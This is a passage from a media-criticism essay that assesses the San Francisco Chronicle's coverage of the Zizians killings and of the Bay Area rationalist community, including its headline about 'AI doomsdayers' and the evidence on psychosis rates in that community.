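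His reasoning is that if killing someone reliably wins the killer a hearing from someone who would otherwise have ignored him, other people may kill to be heard. Refusing every such letter, whatever it says, removes that incentive, as long as people expect the refusal. The argument applies even more strongly to a newspaper, which can offer an audience of many thousands.

This argument has weaknesses here, though. Snyder had not been convicted, and if he is innocent, he committed no crime for the audience to reward. Prosecutors also allege that the motive was to silence a witness, and publicity would not have helped with that. The greater danger is that a future reader who wants attention will see how much Snyder got.

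In the Chronicle's favour, the letter was better evidence of Snyder's beliefs than almost anything else available at the time. Open Vallejo had pieced together his views from social media, a LinkedIn profile and interviews, and Bauman and Brown noted that court records did not explicitly tie him to the group's ideology. He had also won $11,000 in a 2023 research contest on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the intended goals, so readers could reasonably wonder how close he was to the mainstream rationalists. Snyder partly answered that question in the letter, writing among other things that he had turned away from their best-known figure.

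Publication also carried a risk for Snyder, who was 22 and faced a possible death sentence, because prosecutors can generally use what a defendant tells a reporter. In March Judge Ellis ordered the parties not to disseminate evidence from the case. The order came too late to affect the letter and did not bind the newspaper, but such orders are meant to address the concern that publicity may influence jurors, which also applied in February.

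The case for printing Michelle Zajko's statement from jail two months later was clearer. Newspapers had been naming her as a person of interest in her parents' deaths for months, and she was disputing specific claims that reporters could check, so fairness required them to print her reply. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ex-Delco woman linked to extremist group denies killing her parents* (2025) reported that she had written 20 pages by hand, denying the killings and accusing the press of printing speculation as fact. WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native* quotes her denial that there had been a machine gun or "truck-fulls of guns". Judging by other accounts, Snyder's letter was a message to Yudkowsky and did not answer the charge against Snyder.

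The Chronicle was right to report that the letter existed and what it revealed about Snyder's beliefs, which would have taken a few paragraphs. Printing it at length would be harder to defend, because most of the extra text would have done more to satisfy his wish to be heard than to help readers understand the case. The headline reflected poorly on the paper because it promoted the letter's length and the jail phone, making Snyder's performance part of the news.

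## Has the Chronicle portrayed the rationalists fairly?

On 16 May 2025, the Chronicle's reporters on the Zizians case published an article about the wider community that the group had come from. Its headline was "Before killings linked to cultlike 'Zizians,' a string of psychiatric crises befell AI doomsdayers". The headline puts the crises and the killings in one sentence and identifies the people in crisis only by their belief about AI, so a reader could easily conclude that the belief had made them ill.

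### The May 2025 report

According to SFist, the article described two people deeply involved with the rationalists who had mental breakdowns, and two others, both in contact with LaSota, who died by suicide. One person, who went to prison for an assault during a breakdown, spoke anonymously to the paper about the "inherent stress in concluding that humanity is heading toward an apocalypse".

The first death, in 2018, was of a young Polish trans woman who had attended a CFAR event in the Bay Area the year before. She was in close contact with LaSota, who believed that the two halves of a person's brain could differ in gender and be in conflict. The woman's girlfriend told the Chronicle that several factors had probably contributed to her death, including her general mental state. Anna Salamon, CFAR's executive director, told the paper that LaSota had bragged about the theory's effect on the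 woman, though Salamon admitted that calling it bragging was her own interpretation. The second death, in 2021, was of a trans woman from Texas who had met LaSota at a Berkeley meetup. She had left the Bay Area and was living in isolation, and her online exchanges with LaSota and other rationalists were sometimes hostile.

SFist's accounts of the two deaths barely mention fear of AI and focus much more on LaSota's theory and the women's circumstances, so "AI doomsdayers" fits the anonymous person's story far better than the women's. The girlfriend's comment counts in the Chronicle's favour, because reporters determined to blame a single cause would have had reason to leave it out. SFist wrote more bluntly that rationalist ideas had "pushed" at least two people into collapse, but the verb may be SFist's own.

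The rationalists already knew about the deaths. Jessica Taylor, the friend who had warned Bauckholt about the Zizians, described both deaths in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, which she published before any of the killings. She had worked on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. She also wrote about her own psychotic breakdown in 2017 and at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations among people close to MIRI and CFAR. The Chronicle brought these stories to a general audience and added interviews with people who had known the dead.

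### Does fear of AI drive people to crisis?

Four cases cannot show whether rationalists have more breakdowns than similar people do or, if so, why. Among several thousand mostly young adults, some will have breakdowns whatever they believe about AI.

Salamon came closest to giving a count, in a later LessWrong discussion. Lopez, in *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, had complained that the community was too relaxed about how common psychosis was among its members. Salamon replied by listing every full-blown manic or psychotic episode she could easily recall in the extended Bay Area community, 11 in total. At least five involved cannabis or psychedelic drugs, three did not, and she was unsure about the other three. One of the uncertain cases followed a several-week experiment with broken sleep.

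The general population has such episodes too, so Salamon's count of eleven has to be compared with the usual rate. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies and found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder a year for every 100,000 people. Salamon put the community at several thousand people and gave no exact period for her list. Over ten years, the pooled rate would produce about five new cases among 2,000 people, eight among 3,000 and thirteen among 5,000. Because nobody has measured the community's size, her count could be unremarkable or about double the expected number.

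Other adjustments could raise or lower the comparison. Salamon expected that she had forgotten some cases and never heard of others, so the true total is probably higher. But Jongsma and colleagues counted drug-induced psychosis separately, and removing the episodes that involved drugs could cut her list by half. They also found a rate 44 percent higher in men than in women, and earlier research suggests that young people are at greater risk, so we would expect more cases than average in a young and largely male community. The rates also varied so much from place to place that the pooled figure is only a rough guide to Berkeley.

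Even a clearly higher rate would not show that fear of AI was the cause. One participant in the discussion suggested that people who readily abandon conventional beliefs may be less stable to begin with. Lopez accepted this but argued that something still sets off each episode, and that rationalist ideas often seem to be involved. Salamon thought the worst trouble had occurred in shared houses on the community's fringes, where many people had no job and little to steady them. Her impression, mostly from before 2020, was that researchers who think about extinction all day at work did better. If fear of AI were the main cause, one would expect them to have had at least as much trouble.

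A proper study would start with a list of people drawn up in advance, such as everyone CFAR accepted for its workshops over several years. It would record how worried each person was about AI, then follow them all to see who became ill. The comparison group would need to be similar in age, sex, drug use and psychiatric history, perhaps Bay Area programmers with no interest in AI risk. Comparing workshop attendees with people who were accepted but never came would help separate the effect of the workshops from the kind of person who applies.

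A survey that asked about both AI and mental health would be cheaper, and could show whether worry about AI and mental illness go together. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports answers from 5,975 readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, and about 5,500 of them agreed to make their answers public. But a survey could not easily show whether the worry or the illness came first, and people in the middle of a breakdown seldom fill in questionnaires.

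### The case for reporting on the community

A newspaper does not need a controlled study to report that people came to harm. The Chronicle also had good reason to look beyond the Zizians, because LaSota had attended several CFAR programmes. Salamon told Open Vallejo that she had tried to keep LaSota out of a summer fellowship in 2018 and that others had overruled her.

The best support for this kind of reporting comes from the rationalists themselves. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people with links to troubled groups in or near the community for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article in *Asterisk* magazine. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. At one of them, Leverage Research, some researchers came to believe in demons and fought each other with occult rituals.

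Brennan describes how a person might end up in such a group. In the *Sequences*, Yudkowsky seems to promise that anyone who learns to think better can become brilliant and help save humanity. This appeals especially to people with serious problems, many of whom lack the skills or stability to work on AI safety. Some join any project that seems likely to help. If the project has no practical goal, members may spend ten hours at a time analysing one another's motives, see fewer and fewer outsiders, and lose any check on their beliefs. The stakes of AI then make small quarrels feel enormous.

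Fear of AI matters in this account, but so do vulnerability and isolation. One of Brennan's examples shows how much a person's surroundings matter. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined an early rationalist house. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the whole future depended on it. With the community's help, he learned useful skills and became less depressed and more settled.

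Taylor offers the most direct evidence that ideas about AI can contribute to a breakdown. She writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that in 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner and the institute became secretive. People told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract, and discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. She later came to believe that she could destroy everything through subtle movements of her own mind, and she sees a clear connection between that belief and what people had told her. She was afraid that she herself would cause extinction, which is narrower than a fear of extinction. Psychedelic drugs were also involved in her breakdown.

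It is harder to say how far rationalist ideas explain the violence. Brennan is certain that the Zizians acted on an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices, under which one should always escalate when threatened. But Brennan also calls any statement about the group's inner workings speculative, and treats as fact some crimes that no court has yet ruled on. The *New York Times* attributed the killings less to ideology than to revenge and mental illness. In Lind's case, prosecutors allege an ordinary motive, silencing a witness.

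The Zizians and the rationalists certainly share some ideas. *‘Zizian’ follower named ‘person of interest’ in her parents’ killing* (Dodds, 2025) quotes a letter from jail in which Zajko cites functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky helped to develop. She argues that giving in to tyrants and blackmailers produces more of them, and so refuses to cooperate with the justice system. Yudkowsky used much the same reasoning, which does not require violence, when he declined to read Snyder's letter.

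### The rationalists' objections

Some rationalists complained that journalists were treating the Zizians as part of their community when the two groups had been enemies for years. *Member of 'Zizian' group that's linked to six deaths* (Dodds, 2025) reports that the group split off around 2019 after bitter disputes over animal rights and over allegations of sexual abuse and transphobia. Critics of LaSota then set up Zizians.info to warn people about her. A surviving copy, *The Zizians*, calls the group "a peculiar online cult" and was online well before the killings made national news.

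This objection is strong against any article that presents LaSota as a typical rationalist. It is weaker against the May report, which quoted Salamon on how alarming she had found LaSota. Another rationalist pointed out that most articles on the Zizians' beliefs relied heavily on interviews with rationalists and described the conflict at length.

Yudkowsky put some of the blame on the community's tolerance. He told the *New York Times* that early rationalists had thought it important to accept weird people, and that some of those people "turned out to be genuinely crazy" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders*). Salamon went further, telling the *Times* that the belief that AI will bring either utopia or death for everyone was already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Her comment makes it difficult to call the Chronicle's "doomsdayers" purely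 an invention of hostile outsiders.

The word is still unfair to most of the people it covers. It suggests a sect waiting for the end, but many rationalists worry about AI because they think people can prevent the catastrophe. It also makes their reasons sound like symptoms. Whether advanced AI is dangerous depends on how such systems work and who controls them, and a believer's breakdown isn't evidence either way. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's essay on psychosis and suicide around MIRI and CFAR, which Longterm Wiki's *The Rationality Trap* summarises, may be a reasonable criticism of how those organisations treated people, but even if every detail is right, it doesn't make extinction less likely.

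Al-Sibai's own headline, "AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders", is a much clearer case of guilt by association, because it describes LaSota by the one interest she shared with many peaceful researchers and campaigners. The Chronicle's headline at least separates the "Zizians" from the "doomsdayers", although it suggests a connection between them.

Rationalists and their allies have accepted some critical coverage. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Rationalism and EA on the Behind the Bastards podcast*, recommended a hostile four-part series on the Zizians because its host distinguished between being a cult and creating conditions in which cults can form. One of Brennan's interviewees wondered whether rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else and their troubles simply make better stories. That doubt applies to Brennan's article as much as to the Chronicle's.

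### "Cultlike", "death cult" and "Zizian"

The Chronicle's language about the Zizians was fairly restrained by the standards of the press. The headline of its January 2025 profile called them a "mysterious group", and by May the paper had used "cultlike". The Associated Press had already used that word in a story that WHYY carried in April, and Fenton was still using it in November 2026. SFGATE, a separate Hearst newsroom, used "death cult" in a headline about the killings, though in quotation marks.

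The comparison is less flattering when it comes to the rationalists. The *New York Times* published a long portrait of them in August 2025 that did not mention the Zizians, an omission SFist found remarkable (*NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group*, 2025). This went too far the other way, since several leading rationalists had spoken publicly about the connection. But the *Times* showed that a paper could explain the community's fear of AI without reporting on its worst offshoot. The *Independent* was harsher than the Chronicle, and Dodds described the rationalist community as a whole as "cultish" in both articles.

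The defendants reject nearly all of this vocabulary. In her letter, Zajko wrote that she and her friends "aren't a murder cult" and do not call themselves Zizians. She described LaSota as a friend, not her leader. She said there were "multiple groups" and that hers had nothing to do with Snyder, whom she called a "creep". She blamed the label on Zizians.info, which she described as a hoax by the group's stalkers and abusers. Dodds found partial support for this from Octavia Nouzen, who had helped edit the website and now considered it a misleading "smear site". Nouzen had by then declared herself a Zizian, so she was not neutral, but she knew first-hand how the site came about.

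Zajko had an obvious interest in denying that she belonged to a cult, so her denial does not settle the matter, but it does identify a real problem with the word. "Cult" suggests a leader who gives orders and followers who obey, and Brennan reports that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. "Cultlike" leaves room for doubt about how the group worked but keeps most of the stigma. "Associates of LaSota" would have been less vivid but more accurate, at least for the people who had lived with her.

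Zajko complained about "the news media" and "the papers" in general. She dated her letter 9 March 2025, so it cannot be a response to the Chronicle's May report. The rationalists' complaints about guilt by association were also mostly about the press as a whole. The Chronicle shares responsibility for the word "cultlike" with much of the American press, but it chose "AI doomsdayers" for that headline itself.
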